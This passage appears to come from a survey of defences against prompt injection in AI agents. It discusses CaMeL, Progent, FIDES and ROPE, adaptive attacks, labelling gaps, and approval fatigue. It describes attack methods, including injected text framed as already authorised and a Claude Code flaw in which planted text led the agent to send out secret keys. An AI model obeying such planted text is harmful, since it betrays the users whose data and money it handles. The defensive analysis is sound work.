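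A newer system, ROPE, did better. It checks the origin of only the sensitive details in a tool call, such as the recipient of a payment. With ROPE, GPT-4o-mini still completed 43.3% of AgentDyn tasks and Gemini completed 25.0%, while attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time. Some researchers worked on both ROPE and AutoDojo, so an independent test would be useful.

Coding agents are a harder case because they often write free-form commands instead of filling in a tool's fields. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and a CaMeL-style system to such an agent and tested each with five models, using 200 combinations of attack and task. Neither measurably improved security. The result applies only to these adaptations, but it suggests that a design that works for bank transfers may be hard to adapt to a command line.

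### An adaptive test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues point out that researchers had tested most of these systems against fixed attacks, a kind of test that had also made earlier defences look strong. In June 2026, they aimed an adaptive attack at the part of Progent that seemed weakest, the model that revises the rules. The injected text presented the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step so that this model would add it to the permitted actions.

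They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, both as the agent and to write Progent's rules, and ran the test three times. AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without a defence and 4.2% with Progent. The adaptive attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. Progent's developers had found rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% when they tried similar attacks on GPT-4o.

Progent withstood the attack, but the attack may have been weak. The researchers suspect that the attack's gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey it. They didn't try an attack that used only permitted actions, which would leave nothing for the rules to block. One of the three environments provided no evidence about the defence, because no attack succeeded there even without one.

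Under attack, the agent completed 45.2% of tasks without Progent and 27.1% with it. Each task also took about 15 times as many language model calls with Progent. The results in the table suggest that a stronger model might write better rules and block less legitimate work.

### What the guarantees leave out

Rules that restrict a model's actions don't prevent it from giving a false answer. If a planted review causes the quarantined model to describe a bad hotel as excellent, CaMeL can pass the false summary to the user without breaking any policy. CaMeL's guarantee excludes such attacks, and Meta's rule doesn't cover them either. The harm then depends on what the user does with the answer. If he books the hotel himself, the attacker gets what he wanted without any tool call.

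The guarantees also depend on correct labels. FIDES trusts everything users type, including any email they paste into the chat. Costa and colleagues also assume that tool descriptions are trustworthy, so the guarantees don't cover attacks like the one Invariant Labs hid in the description of a tool for adding numbers. Narisetty and colleagues note that the released version of FIDES also trusts data that a developer forgot to label. A stranger's text could therefore trigger a payment if its label is missing.

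Policies can be too loose even when the labels are right. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in Claude Code, which asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites. Its developers had let one command for testing network connections run without approval, so an attacker could plant text that got Claude Code to use that command to send out secret keys.

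Information can also leak indirectly. Suppose a program opens a public web page only if a private file contains a certain word. By checking for the visit, the page's owner can learn whether the file contains the word, even though no private text leaves the company. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system.

### When the agent has to act on what it reads

Critics object that the most useful agents have to let strangers' text influence what they do. One AgentDojo task is to pay a bill stored in a file that gives the amount and the payee's account. A rule against paying accounts named in untrusted files would block the real bill as well as a forged one. This is a practical form of Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's dilemma about requests that look the same whether they are honest or not.

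*AutoDojo* found that such tasks are also the most vulnerable. When the user specified everything, the fixed attack succeeded against an undefended GPT-4o-mini in 43.3% of cases. When the user told the agent to do whatever a document said, it succeeded in 87.5%, though only four tasks were like this. Progent reduced that rate to 8.3%, but for many of these tasks Progent's rules allowed the agent only to read, so the agent couldn't do the user's work either.

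Designers can reply that a policy may include named exceptions. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar. The quarantined model reads the emails and outputs only yes or no. The planner receives that one word, which is too short to contain an instruction, so a policy can allow the planner to create an event based on it. The quarantined model then fills in the event's details.

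An attacker who controls one of the emails can get a false meeting into the calendar, but he can't turn the task into a bank transfer. He can still choose the title and the guests, so the policy would ideally also block automatic invitations to strangers. Similarly, a company could let its assistant pay bills automatically only if the account is one the company has paid before and the amount is below a limit. A forged bill with a new account would then need a person's approval.

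Exceptions like these answer the objection for routine tasks that someone has anticipated. They help less with an open-ended request such as "deal with my email", because nobody knows beforehand which actions it will require. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats translating such requests into exact policies as an unsolved research problem. Another response is to give up some flexibility. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, discusses a paper whose designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Such designs would suit an assistant that only handles invoices, but not a general-purpose one.

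### Asking the user

When no rule settles whether an action is allowed, most of these systems ask the user, because he knows what he meant and that information isn't available to any filter or policy. If he asked the assistant to send Bob a document and the confirmation box shows an address he has never seen, he has a good chance of stopping the attack. He is less likely to stop a request to send an invoice to a supplier's fake new accountant, because the box would look the same if the accountant were real.

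A confirmation box also depends on the user reading it. In a survey for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 people who used AI agents said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away. The sample is tiny, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports about agents' handling of files, found similar behaviour. Users' approvals contributed to the problem in 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script doesn't show what is in the script. These reports can't show how often a confirmation box prevented harm, because people seldom report harm that was avoided.

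People who are asked for approval too often may start granting it without checking, which researchers call approval fatigue. If an assistant asked for approval 40 times a day, its user would see 9,200 requests in a working year of 230 days, and perhaps one would come from an attacker. By then the user would have learned that clicking yes is almost always right. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect tiredness or deadlines instead of trust, so a developer could be wrong to treat a hundred past approvals as permission for the next action.

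Asking users for permission less often should help. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported 84% fewer permission requests in Claude Code when the agent could act freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer. The sandbox protects the user only if its limits are set correctly. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that restricts "Always Allow" to a particular boundary, such as one folder, so a careless click grants less access. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests telling users whether an action can be undone and warning them more strongly when it can't.

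Anthropic has replaced many of the approval questions with auto mode, partly to reduce fatigue. Willison reports that it is now the default in Claude Code for several paid plans. Auto mode may well make better decisions than a tired person who approves everything, but the user again depends on a detector.

### Why these designs do little against jailbreaks

CaMeL, FIDES and Progent all treat the user's request as the standard for what the agent should do. If the user asks for an attack on somebody's network, CaMeL's privileged model receives that request as trusted input. Unless the model refuses, it writes a plan for the attack, and the interpreter protects that plan from interference by third parties. Asking the user for confirmation doesn't help, because the user wants the attack and will approve it. Many jailbreaks also need no tools. Instructions for making a nerve agent are harmful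 as text, so a check on tool calls can't block them.

Limits set by the company can still restrain a dishonest user. A cap on refunds works whether a customer persuades the chatbot directly or plants the request in a document. Code outside the model can also protect particular secrets. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences with an attacking program that kept revising its prompts to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When ordinary code checked the model's answers, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. The code can search for secrets because the company knows them in advance, but the company can't list every sentence that would help someone build a weapon.
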